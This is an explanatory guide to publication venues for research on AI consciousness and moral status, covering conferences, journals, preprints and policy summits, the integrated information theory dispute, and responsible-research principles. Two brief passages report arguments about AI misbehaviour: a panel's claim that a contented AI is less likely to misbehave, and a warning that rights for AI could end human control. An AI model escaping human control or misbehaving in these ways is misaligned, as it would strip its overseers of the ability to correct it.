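# Choosing publication venues for AI consciousness and AI moral status research

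## What a venue provides, and why AI consciousness papers are hard to place

Research on AI consciousness and AI moral status asks whether artificial systems could have experiences, and whether people could have duties to them. Neuroscientists, philosophers, machine-learning researchers and lawyers all contribute, and each group publishes in its own places under its own rules. A venue is a conference, journal, workshop, policy gathering or online archive of papers. The venue determines who checks a paper and who is likely to read it, and affects how much an outsider can conclude from the paper's acceptance.

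Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. An entity has moral status, or is a "moral patient", if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have duties to it directly. AI welfare is the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself, and what to do if they can. Many philosophers hold that only a being with experiences can have moral status, since nothing can feel good or bad to a being without them. If they are right, evidence that an AI system is conscious is also evidence that people may owe it something.

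Experts disagree about how consciousness relates to moral status. According to the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda*, some think moral status requires sentience, roughly the capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain, while others think consciousness is enough. Still others would grant moral status to anything with robust agency, the ability to set and pursue its own goals.

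### Selection, criticism, audience and record

A venue can provide four things, though few venues provide all of them well: selection, criticism, an audience, and a citable record. Selection means that qualified judges picked the paper, which gives readers who cannot check it themselves a reason to trust it. Criticism means comments that improve the paper, whether from referees' reports or from questions after a talk. The audience is whoever sees the work. A citable record is a fixed, dated version that later authors can point to. For example, a conference may select papers from short abstracts and send back no comments. A small workshop may offer excellent criticism but accept most submissions.

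An archival venue formally publishes a paper in a permanent record, and most journals will not take a paper that has already been published this way. A non-archival venue accepts a paper for a talk or poster and usually lets the authors submit it to a journal afterwards. An author can therefore often get comments from machine-learning researchers at a non-archival workshop and then publish the paper in a philosophy journal.

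A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. The best-known archives for this research are arXiv, which covers computer science among other fields, and PsyArXiv, which covers psychology. Moderators may screen submissions and restrict some kinds of paper, but no referee judges the argument. A preprint therefore provides a record and sometimes a large audience, but any selection or criticism has to come from elsewhere.

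Posting early can also interfere with blind review, in which the venue hides names to keep reputation from influencing the judgement. In single-blind review, the referees know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who refereed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. A referee can find a preprint's authors by searching for its title, so double-blind venues often set rules on how authors may post or advertise their work. Even without searching, a referee may guess who wrote a paper because the field is so small.

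### The example paper

In an invented paper, called "the example paper" below, researchers plant a known pattern in the internal activity of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), ask the model what it notices about its own state, and count how often the answer matches the pattern. The model does better than chance. The researchers interpret this result using a higher-order theory of consciousness, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. They infer that the model may have moral status, and they recommend that AI companies run the test on every new model before release and adopt protections for the models that pass.

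A machine-learning researcher needs to review the experiment. A hint in the prompt could have revealed the answer, or the planted pattern could have pushed the model towards the matching word without the model monitoring its own state. Someone who runs such experiments will know which controls rule out these explanations, but a philosopher of law probably won't.

A consciousness scientist would have to judge whether a correct report amounts to the self-representation that higher-order theorists have in mind, and what exactly might be conscious. Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness* reports that researchers at a November 2025 meeting on AI welfare in Berkeley could not say whether an AI mind would belong to the model's weights (the stored numbers that fix its behaviour), to the persona that users meet, or to a single conversation. The example paper would have to adopt one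 of these answers, and a machine-learning referee might not notice the choice.

A moral philosopher would scrutinize the inference to moral status most closely. The experiment, if it worked, would suggest some kind of experience but leave open whether any of it is pleasant or painful. A reader who thinks moral status requires sentience could accept the experiment and the theory and still reject the conclusion.

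The recommended policy calls for a specialist in law or company governance, who would ask what the test costs and whether companies could train their models to fail it. The specialist would also compare the harm of a false positive, which restricts people for the sake of something without interests, with the harm of a false negative, which leaves a being that matters unprotected.

A survey of 635 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, co-sponsored by the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, found that both groups supported using multidisciplinary expertise to assess subjective experience in AI. Editors rarely assemble that range of expertise for one paper. They ask two or three referees, mostly from the field they know, and a referee who can assess only one step of the argument can't vouch for much of the conclusion. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being sound,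 independently of the others, the chance that all four were sound would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### No agreed theory and no agreed test

Even a perfect review panel would have no agreed standard to apply. In *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* (2025), Bayne recalls that he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth reviewed 22 brain-based theories of consciousness in 2022, and that the writer Robert Kuhn, using a looser criterion, counted more than 200 in 2024. Cleeremans and co-authors (2025) argue that advances in AI have made the problem urgent, but there is still no accepted test. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth writes that nobody can now give a definitive answer about AI, because researchers do not agree on the minimal conditions sufficient for consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says more bluntly, at the start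 of his 2026 book draft *AI and Consciousness*, that the experts do not know.

The choice of theory can decide the verdict on the example paper before anyone looks at the data. Accurate self-report counts for a good deal under a higher-order theory but much less under integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on the hardware's physical structure, not the software's output. Integrated information theory has also been the subject of the field's worst public quarrel.

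### The dispute over integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced integrated information theory about twenty years ago. He starts from features he takes every experience to have, such as unity, and infers what physical structure a system would need to have experiences. In the theory, a quantity called Φ (phi) measures how conscious a system is. The theory implies that some very simple systems are conscious. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, the philosopher Philip Goff cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that these would include an inactive grid of connected logic gates.

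In 2018 a team called the Cogitate Consortium began planning a joint test of integrated information theory and a prominent rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories endorsed the design. The test involved 267 volunteers, eight laboratories and three methods of recording brain activity (New York Times, 2025). Integrated information theory predicted activity towards the back of the brain for as long as a volunteer saw an image. Workspace theory predicted responses towards the front when the image appeared and again when it vanished. The results matched some of each theory's predictions and contradicted others.

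The team presented these results publicly before peer review. Liad Mudrik, one of its leaders, announced them in a Manhattan theatre in June 2023, during the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Successful predictions appeared in green and failed ones in red, and integrated information theory had the most green. Snaprud's *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* reports that the neuroscientist Megan Peters objected to presenting the results as a horse race and to addressing journalists before independent researchers could review the data. The philosopher David Chalmers, who helped organise the event, later thought a quieter release might have been better.

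Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, refereed the study for *Nature* that July and judged it harshly. He posted his report online in August, then helped write an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The letter appeared on PsyArXiv in mid-September with 124 signatories.

The critics had two main complaints, one about publicity and one about testability. Lau told Scientific American, for *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, that the theory had weak support but was presented as established. Some signatories held that the theory's core assumptions can't be tested by experiment, so a successful prediction about brain activity lends those assumptions little support.

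Defenders replied that the theory does make testable predictions, and Mudrik pointed out that her team had just falsified one. Tim Bayne, a critic of the theory, still defended its scientific standing in The Conversation and cited a survey in which almost half of the respondents had called it promising. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and former student of Tononi's, complained in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the letter had about ten times as many signatories as citations. He also argued that every theory of consciousness lacks decisive tests.

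The exchange reached *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, which has five named authors and 98 further members of a group called IIT-Concerned. Tononi, Albantakis and 20 colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their theory accounts for experience in objective, testable terms and is backed by decades of mathematical and empirical work. They saw the attack as a symptom of crisis in computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) wrote a third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. Seth said in Nautilus that they found the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted and the theory's defence also flawed.

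Seth also concedes that the Cogitate predictions did not test the core claims of either theory. This supports the critics' narrower point that the central ideas of integrated information theory remain untested. But the concession also applies to the rival theory, so it is no reason to call only one of them pseudoscience.

*Nature* published the Cogitate paper on 30 April 2025, 22 months after the evening in the theatre. Some people had formed their opinions before then. A few weeks after the letter appeared, one of Mudrik's doctoral students defended a dissertation, and the examiner, a neurobiologist, began by asking why they were discussing consciousness at all when it was pseudoscience. Snaprud heard this from Mudrik, so it is one side's account, but any author in the field runs the risk that outsiders won't distinguish a disputed theory from the whole subject. Lau's part in the affair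 points to another difficulty, which is that the people best qualified to referee a paper on consciousness often have a theory of their own at stake.

### What Butlin and Lappas ask of researchers

Some researchers have tried to write down how people in this position should behave. The most direct attempt is by Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. Patrick Butlin is a philosopher, and Theodoros Lappas works at the Athens University of Economics and Business and at Conscium, a London company that funded Butlin's work on the paper. They reject the moratorium on such research that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, and ask research organisations to make voluntary, public commitments to five principles:

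- Research should aim to prevent the mistreatment and suffering of conscious AI systems and to understand the benefits and risks of AI consciousness.
- Organisations should try to build conscious systems only if doing so serves those aims and they have effective safeguards against suffering.
- Development should go in phases, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
- Organisations should share knowledge under a transparent protocol, within limits.
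- Organisations should not make overconfident or misleading public statements about their ability to understand or create conscious AI.

Under the principle on sharing, organisations should by default be open with the public, other researchers and the authorities. The exception is information that could enable irresponsible people to build conscious systems and then mistreat them or let them cause harm. Such knowledge is dual-use because a laboratory could use an account of what makes a system conscious either to avoid creating a being that suffers or to create one. When organisations communicate about their work, Butlin and Lappas also want them to admit how uncertain it is and consider its effect on public opinion and policy.

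Most of the example paper falls under the default, and its authors could publish it anywhere. If they had also found a training method that made the model look more conscious by the theory's criteria, they would need to decide before posting a preprint whether to withhold the method, because copies stay in circulation. They would also have to avoid venues that require complete code. The communication principle matters most for the title and abstract, which are often all that journalists and officials read. "Language model shows signs of consciousness" would be hard to defend, but "A language model's reports partly match its internal states" claims only what the experiment measured. A press event before review, like the one in New York, fits the principle poorly.

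Butlin and Lappas submitted their own paper to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in September 2024 and posted it on arXiv on 13 January 2025. The journal published it in March, in the AI & Society track of volume 82. The preprint let people read the paper about two months earlier. It may also have caused confusion about the paper's status, since on 6 February the Taipei Times (2025) already described it as published in the journal. The journal suited the paper's purpose because the principles address organisations that do AI research, whose staff read AI journals. At least one organisation has since adopted all five principles, according to PRISM's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*.

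Critics have objected to limits of this kind, but in neighbouring debates and without naming Butlin and Lappas. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that severe restrictions could push research into hidden settings with little oversight. That warning concerns limits on doing the research, so it applies only partly to limits on sharing it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is more relevant because it discusses exceptions for hazardous information in AI safety generally. It warns that such an exception could become "a cover for selective opacity" unless the rules specify who decides, by what criteria and with what accountability. A company could otherwise use the exception to withhold commercial secrets rather than dangerous information.

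That work proposes a committee for each decision to withhold information, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and an outside expert in the subject. The publication would name the members, and they would sign a public log. Butlin and Lappas's transparent protocol goes some way towards this, but it leaves the decision with the organisation that holds the information. Authors who withhold something could adopt the stricter practice on their own by describing in general terms what is missing and naming the people who approved the omission.

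## Consciousness-science conferences and policy gatherings

Consciousness conferences and policy gatherings mostly choose talks from abstracts or invite speakers. A speaker presents for perhaps twenty minutes and gets comments and contacts, but usually no publication. The full paper can normally still go to a journal. Outsiders can infer less from a conference acceptance than from a journal article, because nobody at the conference had to approve the whole argument.

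### The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) holds a major annual meeting for researchers. According to ASSC's *Sponsor & Exhibitor* page, about 500 people from more than 40 countries attend, ranging from graduate students to heads of laboratories. The Cogitate team made its announcement in the theatre at the 2023 meeting in New York.

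According to ASSC's *Submissions* page for the 2026 meeting in Santiago, Chile, two raters independently judge each abstract on its relevance to the association's aims and its scientific quality. For empirical work, quality means clear aims and results, and sound methods and conclusions. For theoretical work, the raters consider the conceptual rationale, the robustness of the argument, its significance for theory and the soundness of the conclusions. A philosopher therefore doesn't need data to be accepted. There are no separate criteria for a paper that draws an ethical conclusion from an experiment, so its authors would have to decide whether to present it as empirical or theoretical.

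The ASSC call for abstracts gives no acceptance rate, so a reader who sees a talk there on someone's CV can't tell how selective the raters were.

Groups can also propose a two-hour symposium, which must have four speakers. ASSC's organisers look for a timely topic and complementary talks, and they particularly value proposals that apply different methods to a shared question. They also consider the panel's diversity. A tutorial lasts three hours, has one to six presenters, and teaches researchers about a subject they don't know. Nobody may apply for both a symposium and a tutorial.

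The most prominent events in ASSC's 2026 programme were not visibly about AI. ASSC's *Speakers* page names six keynote speakers, nearly all from departments or institutes of psychology and brain science. Its *Satellite Meetings* page describes two workshops to follow the conference, neither of them about AI. One was on combining first-person reports with neuroscience, and in the other early-career researchers would plan new studies of open data, including Cogitate's. These events are weak evidence about the ordinary talks, where most work on AI would appear, and the call for symposia did include computer science among the disciplines it welcomed. Still, an author presenting work on language models at ASSC can expect an audience that mainly studies brains.

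The example paper would do best there if presented as an experiment. The abstract could describe the planted pattern, the controls against hints in the prompt and the rate of correct reports, and then say what a higher-order theorist should conclude from the result. All of that fits the empirical criteria. The abstract should leave out the step to moral status, which goes beyond what the experiment measured and would give a rater a reason to mark down the conclusions. It should also leave out the proposed release policy, which has little to do with the association's subject. The paper would draw questions from people who know exactly what higher-order theories require, and probably fewer from people who know how a language model can produce the right word for the wrong reason.

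A symposium could fill that gap by letting the authors present the experiment alongside a higher-order theorist, a defender of integrated information theory and a machine-learning researcher who doubts the controls. This is harder to organise and gives each speaker only about half an hour, but it would bring together more of the needed expertise than two or three referees usually do.

ASSC has announced that its next meeting will be in Beijing from 16 to 19 June 2027, with Sheng He of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chairing the local organising committee. For the Santiago meeting, symposium proposals were due seven months ahead and abstracts about four months ahead. If Beijing follows the same pattern, abstracts will be due in February 2027. Authors who also want a published article can submit the full paper separately, for example to ASSC's journal, *Neuroscience of Consciousness*.

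### Models of Consciousness

Models of Consciousness is a younger conference, run by the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science. It began at Oxford in 2019 for people who try to state theories of consciousness mathematically, as integrated information theory does with Φ. *Models of Consciousness 2025* (2025), the association's call for the sixth meeting, at Hokkaido University in Japan, describes the format. Participants applied for a 25-minute slot, including five minutes for questions, or a five-minute lightning talk. The organising committee could promote a few applicants to a longer slot with no competing session. Anyone could apply with any topic in the field.

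The Models of Consciousness conference has gradually moved towards AI. In 2025, "Research on Artificial Consciousness" was one of three core themes, alongside quantum approaches and a theme on philosophy and mathematical descriptions of experience. The seventh meeting, scheduled for 12 to 16 October 2026 at the University of Copenhagen, has four themes, including "AI, LLMs, and consciousness science" (LLMs are large language models). None of the four titles includes mathematics or quantum theory. The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science's *Models of Consciousness 2026* (2026) lists the university's computer science department and its Centre for the Philosophy of AI among the hosts. Applications to speak closed on 16 June, and parallel sessions and posters are planned, according to the association's notice *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026* (2026).

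Small-group discussion takes up part of the programme. In 2025 participants could suggest questions and vote on them during the conference. The Copenhagen organisers had a more ambitious plan for joint work "towards a methodological and conceptual consensus", inspired by the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum physics. A field with dozens of rival theories is unlikely to reach consensus in five days. The discussions could still help the example paper specify what in an AI system might be conscious, since anyone who states a theory mathematically has to say what system the equations describe. ASSC's raters might overlook that problem.

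### The Science of Consciousness and the effect of company

The Science of Consciousness (TSC) is easy to confuse with ASSC because their names are nearly the same and both meetings are interdisciplinary and about the same size. The Center for Consciousness Studies (2025), at the University of Arizona, expected more than 500 people to attend TSC in person in 2025, including scientists, philosophers, educators, meditators, artists, and "interested public and seekers".

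The Arizona Astrobiology Center's *TSC 2026 Conference Announcement & Call for Abstracts* lists "Can AI be conscious?" among thirteen themes, along with "Quantum brain biology", "Awakening & enlightenment" and "Extra-ocular vision" (seeing without the eyes). The plenary speakers included the physicist Roger Penrose and the wellness author Deepak Chopra. The five-member programme committee included the president of the Institute of Noetic Sciences, an organisation known for research on psychic phenomena. Three of the committee members were also plenary speakers.

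The call sorts abstracts into six categories, from neuroscience to "Experiential Approaches", but gives no criteria for judging them. It lists two different deadlines, 5 and 15 November, with decisions due by 30 November, which left reviewers two to four weeks. Successful authors could get a 20-minute talk with five minutes of questions. Standard registration cost $550.

None of this makes a paper presented there worse. *Are LLMs Capable of Achieving Consciousness and In turn Artificial General Intelligence?* (Mithun, 2025), an abstract accepted for the 2025 conference, argues that language models have none of the features that earlier writers expected of conscious machines. The same abstract could have gone to ASSC without surprising its raters. But an outsider who looks up the conference will see the other themes before the paper, and since the pseudoscience letter, consciousness researchers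 have had particular reason to worry about what outsiders will infer.

How much the other speakers at a conference matter probably depends on who the author is. Robert Long, the philosopher who directs the AI welfare nonprofit Eleos, was on the same list of plenary speakers as Chopra. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic still had Eleos carry out an outside review in 2026 for the welfare assessment of its model Claude Mythos. People who make decisions about AI welfare already knew Long's work. The example paper would depend more on the venue's reputation if its authors were unknown, and ASSC would serve it better with company lawyers and officials. TSC would make more sense for a talk aimed at the general public.

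### UCLA's meeting on biological naturalism

Some conferences favour papers that support a particular view. The University of California, Los Angeles scheduled one on biological naturalism for 5 and 6 November 2026. Biological naturalism is a family of views on which consciousness requires certain biological properties, so that an ordinary computer could not be conscious however it behaved. In the call for abstracts, *CFA: Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), the organisers Josh Armstrong, Hayley Clatterbuck and Bob Fischer wrote that they mainly wanted papers that "develop, refine, or extend" the view. They were less interested in criticism of the view or its competitors, though they welcomed critics who identified an obstacle in order to overcome it.

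Authors submitted up to 1,000 words, prepared for blind review, and received a decision within a month of the deadline. Graduate students and untenured faculty could get help with travel. The keynote speakers included the philosophers of mind Ned Block, Jonathan Birch and Peter Godfrey-Smith.

The organisers imposed the restriction because defenders of functionalism, the usual rival to biological naturalism, have worked out their view in much more detail, and a general debate might have spent two days on familiar objections. The drawback is that acceptance shows only that the reviewers thought a paper could help to develop biological naturalism, not that they found it more convincing than functionalism. An author would therefore be wrong to cite the talk as evidence for biological naturalism.

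The example paper assumes the opposite, that a language model with the right self-representation might be conscious. To fit the call, it would have had to address the reverse question of which missing biological property would make an accurate self-report irrelevant. The call did list the implications for AI welfare among its possible topics.

### NYU's summit and its 2023 workshop

New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy held its Mind, Ethics, and Policy Summit in New York on 10 and 11 April 2026. About 80 people took part, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter. They discussed the consciousness, sentience and agency of nonhumans, including AI systems, and what moral, legal and political status nonhumans should have. Ned Block gave a keynote called "If Consciousness is Biological, Can AI Be Conscious?", which is now online.

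The summit seems to have been invitation-only. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy does not list it among the current or past calls on its opportunities page, which in June 2026 had nothing open for 2027 either. On its home page, the centre asks people who want to take part in its work to write to its director, Jeff Sebo, or its programme coordinator. The newsletter does not break the 80 participants down by profession, and the word "policy" in the title is not enough to infer that many policymakers came.

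In 2023 the centre ran an open competition for PhD students and early-career faculty in any field. Winners received $500 and a paid trip to ASSC's New York meeting, where they also spoke at a workshop on animal and AI consciousness. Applicants sent a CV, a cover letter and a draft of up to 10,000 words that readers from other disciplines could follow. Published work was eligible if it had appeared in 2021 or later. The judges therefore saw much more of each paper than ASSC raters do, and the winners' audience included ASSC attendees. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, as the centre was then called, listed two doctoral students in psychology and three philosophers as the winners. The example paper would have suited the competition if it had an early-career author, since the workshop covered both the science and the ethics.

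At the 2026 summit, the most interesting parts of the example paper would have been the two that ASSC would discourage, the inference to moral status and the release policy. Philosophers could have challenged the inference, and lawyers could have asked who would enforce the test. But the authors would have needed an invitation, which is weak evidence that anyone had checked the experiment, and they would not have received a referee's report. It would make sense to have machine-learning researchers examine the controls first, then bring the policy to a gathering like this one.

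### The Eleos and Sentient Futures events

The Berkeley meeting in November 2025 was the first Eleos Conference on AI Consciousness and Welfare, a three-day event. Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness* describes a crowd of philosophers, cognitive scientists, "rationalists" (members of a largely online community concerned with reasoning and the risks of AI) and others. Long and Sebo led a panel on whether AI safety and AI welfare conflict. They argued that the two mostly support each other, since an AI system that is content with its work should be less likely to misbehave.

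*Takeaways from the Eleos Conference on AI Consciousness*, a post by an attendee, sorts the lessons into philosophical, legal and technical ones, shares papers that people recommended in conversation, and complains that philosophers avoid bold claims about the minds of language models. This is probably a wider range of comment than ASSC would offer, though it is less systematic than a referee's report.

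Eleos asked people to register their interest in the second conference, planned for 18 to 20 September 2026, again in Berkeley. The programme was to include talks, panels and a poster session. A poster would have suited the example paper because its authors could have explained the experiment to machine-learning researchers and the ethics to philosophers in the same session.

Sentient Futures runs events with a broader scope, covering how AI and other new technologies will affect animals as well as AI systems that might be sentient. In October 2025 it held a two-day "unconference" in New York, where attendees proposed the sessions on the spot. Standard tickets cost $150. Of the 31 people who answered Sentient Futures' survey afterwards, 26 said they had made at least one connection that might speed up their work, such as a new collaborator or a job lead. Some also found the sessions unfocused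 or said that a few people dominated them. People who enjoyed the event may have been more likely to respond. The survey was about contacts, so it doesn't show whether anyone's paper improved.

The organisation's larger summits select speakers by application. The next is in San Francisco from 12 to 14 March 2027. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027* (Li and Zoe L, 2026) invited proposals for talks and workshops on subjects including machine consciousness and AI policy, with a deadline of 16 October 2026. Speakers get free tickets.

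### Do these gatherings reach decision-makers?

Organisers often say or imply that policymakers attend their events. Eleos named policymakers among the people its 2026 conference would gather, and Sentient Futures promised that its February 2026 summit, with 200 to 300 attendees, would include people with backgrounds in government and policy. However, people who spend a weekend discussing AI welfare probably already take it seriously. To Transformer's reporter, the first Eleos conference seemed perhaps the one place where most people had thought hard about AI consciousness.

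The attendee names that organisers publish support the objection with regard to governments. Sentient Futures' announcements for its 2026 and 2027 Bay Area summits together named twelve expected attendees, including charity leaders, researchers, an editor and the head of a company that simulates fly brains. None was listed with a government post. Officials may have come without being advertised, but an author can't count on meeting one.

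The objection matters less for AI companies. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, appears in both announcements, and Anthropic was already interested in AI welfare, so his inclusion also fits the objection. But an employee who accepts that AI welfare matters still has to decide whether a particular test is worth running, and may be able to get a company to try it. A sympathetic engineer at a poster session could help the example paper's release test more than a legislator hearing of the subject for the first time.

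Authors can also go to the companies directly. Sebo's *Curriculum vitae* (2026) records that in February 2025 he and Long gave a talk called "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The talk shared its title with a preprint they had posted with eight co-authors a few months earlier. Sebo also spoke at Google in July and at a Google workshop on AI consciousness and welfare in November. Such visits can reach employees who would never travel to a conference on the subject. These visits too depend on some prior interest inside the company. Anthropic, for example, had given Sebo's NYU programme $198,200 in 2023. Most authors lack such connections but can start making them at a gathering.

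### *The Rights Monster*

In November 2026, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre tried to influence policy without a gathering by publishing a 27-page working paper on its own website, with a downloadable PDF and a ready-made citation. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against legal personhood for AI. Hoel had defended integrated information theory against the pseudoscience letter, and Aguirre is from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI.

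The argument has two parts, one for each kind of person the law recognises. Natural persons have rights because of what they are, while "juristic" persons, such as corporations, have them because it is convenient for others. Hoel and Aguirre hold that an AI system could deserve natural personhood only if it had a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good or bad experiences. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. They argue that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms, with no single lasting subject. On juristic personhood, they warn that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to run a company with no humans in it, would lead to further rights until people lost control.

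They recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that courts be able to see how an AI reached its decisions. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

Publishing this way let the authors choose when to release the paper. They report that at least four US states already prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. A legislator's assistant can find and quote the paper today, which isn't possible with most conference talks. But no editor or programme committee had to approve it, so a reader who can't judge the neuroscience has to rely on the reputations of the authors and their organisations. Putting the paper online also doesn't show that any lawmaker has read it.

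A short policy paper based on the example paper could be posted in the same way. Hoel and Aguirre would oppose it, because they would rather companies avoid building models that might pass such a test than protect the ones that do. An official comparing it with their paper would want to know whether anyone independent had checked the example paper's experiment.

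## Journals in philosophy and consciousness science

Journals are the usual place to get an independent check of a paper, because referees read the full paper and not just an abstract. Review takes months, most papers are rejected, and a rejected author may receive no comments.

### From submission to decision

An editor reads each new submission first and rejects many without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Editors at Neuroscience of Consciousness desk-reject papers they find irrelevant to the journal or not of high enough priority, according to its *Journal Policies*. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, gives a longer list of reasons from TACL, a language-technology journal, including wrong format, invented citations, unsuitable topic and weak content. In some months TACL's editors desk-reject two-thirds of submissions. A second editor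 checks each desk rejection unless the only fault is the format.

If the paper isn't rejected at this stage, the editor looks for referees, usually two. In *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research* (Vesma 2026), a social-science editor said that finding them typically takes fifteen or twenty invitations and sometimes eighty or more. The editor also said that referees aren't closely matched to a paper's disciplines. This is one person's experience, from a study of a single British university, but it suggests why a paper that needs four kinds of expertise may get two referees with the same expertise.

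After the referees report, the editor accepts the paper, rejects it or asks the authors to revise and resubmit. A request to revise is the best first verdict most authors can hope for. The APA survey's page on the *European Journal of Philosophy*, where authors report their experiences with the journal, lists 228 first verdicts, including 174 rejections, 32 requests to revise and resubmit, and 16 acceptances. Revised and conditionally accepted papers did much better, with 25 acceptances in 35 verdicts. Authors reported receiving comments on 44% of submissions.

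The *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* (EuJAP) compiles its own figures in *acceptance rates and review time*, and they are easier to find than those of most philosophy journals. The table compares EuJAP's figures with those of the other two journals.

| Journal | Acceptance rate | Average time to first decision | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* | 16.3% (2025) | 80 days, leaving out desk rejections (2024) | The journal |
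| *European Journal of Philosophy* | About 18%, counting revised papers | 3.3 months | Authors who chose to respond |
| *Neuroscience of Consciousness* | None on its policy page | 6 weeks | The journal |

Acceptance rates can change quickly. EuJAP accepted about 26 of 42 submissions (61%) in 2021. In 2025, it received 88 submissions and published 14. The best-known philosophy journals are even more selective. The blog post *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3* complains that the discipline produces prestige by keeping these journals' acceptance rates so low.

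### A general philosophy journal

Referees at a general philosophy journal can check whether a conclusion follows, whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, and whether the author has answered known objections. In the example paper, they would concentrate on the step from accurate self-report to moral status, and would probably ask whether a planted pattern is the kind of mental state that higher-order theories are about. They would be much less likely to notice a prompt that gave away the answer, and might accept the reported success rate without questioning it.

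An editor would probably reject the example paper in its present form, since pages of experimental method followed by a short moral argument could reasonably seem to belong elsewhere. The authors would do better to write a different paper, taking the experimental result as a premise and asking what follows about a language model's moral status if it can report its own states accurately. That argument would still be worth reading if someone later found a flaw in the experiment.

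Review time is a particular problem for work on AI. Journals generally refuse papers that another journal is considering, so authors have to submit to one at a time. At 3.3 months per verdict, three rejections would take about ten months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model used in the experiment. A philosophical argument about self-report in general would stay relevant longer.

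### How a special issue's framing matters

A special issue can spare an unusual paper some of this trouble, because the guest editors have already said they want papers on its subject. Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne edited one for the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. In their call for papers, *After “Consciousness”*, they asked what would happen if people stopped using the word "consciousness" when they think about AI. They suspected that the word causes verbal disputes and has little connection with what matters ethically or politically. Contributors could assess that suspicion, propose a replacement vocabulary or develop new concepts specific to AI. Papers could be up to about 10,000 words long, and the editors considered them as they arrived until the deadline of 1 June 2026.

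The experimental half of the example paper would have suited this call surprisingly well. AI-Humanity's *After “Consciousness”*, the outline of a workshop project with the same title, suggests that higher-order theorists replace talk of consciousness with terms such as "tracking accuracy" and "introspective calibration". The experiment more or less measures tracking accuracy, so the authors could describe their result in those terms without losing anything.

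The moral half of the example paper would have been harder to adapt, because the paper argues from self-report to consciousness and then from consciousness to moral status. Without the consciousness step, its authors would have to show that accurate self-monitoring matters morally in its own right. The AI-Humanity outline proposes investigating moral status, preferences and suffering without first settling what "consciousness" refers to. Someone who thinks moral status requires sentience could object that asking about suffering is already asking about conscious experience, whatever word is used.

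A paper raising that objection in defence of the word "consciousness" would have fitted the call. The first guiding question was whether to drop the word at all, and the workshop outline includes a session on what would be lost by dropping it. But a paper that used the word throughout without defending it would have looked as if its authors had not read the call.

Other special issues accept the word without question but impose a different condition. Gouveia's *Special Issue on Phenomenology, 4E Cognition, and the Frontiers of Artificial Consciousness* invited papers for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* by 31 October 2025. "4E" approaches hold that cognition is embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through activity and extended beyond the brain. For that issue, the example paper would have needed to explain why the self-reports of a system without a body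 should count as evidence.

Referees for a special issue are likely to know the debate well, which improves their criticism of a paper's argument. But they may also share the editors' assumptions and fail to question them. If they are mostly philosophers, they are no more likely than a general journal's referees to spot a faulty control in an experiment.

### *Neuroscience of Consciousness*

*Neuroscience of Consciousness* publishes experimental, theoretical and philosophical papers on the biological basis of consciousness. Its listed topics include metacognition (a mind's monitoring of its own states), higher-order consciousness, and consciousness in machines. Papers need not address biology directly if their relevance to it is clear. The editors do not normally accept papers proposing "alternative physical foundations for consciousness", which probably rules out much of the quantum theorising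 welcome at TSC.

*Beyond computational equivalence* (Palminteri and Wu, 2026) shows that a paper about machines can succeed there without reporting an experiment. Palminteri and Wu criticise the usual way of assessing AI systems, which is to look for the computations that some theory associates with consciousness in humans. This requires a well-supported theory of which computations matter and a system transparent enough to inspect, and in their view researchers have neither. They would accept matching computations as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but they don't think a match is necessary. They propose attributing consciousness to a system when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour.

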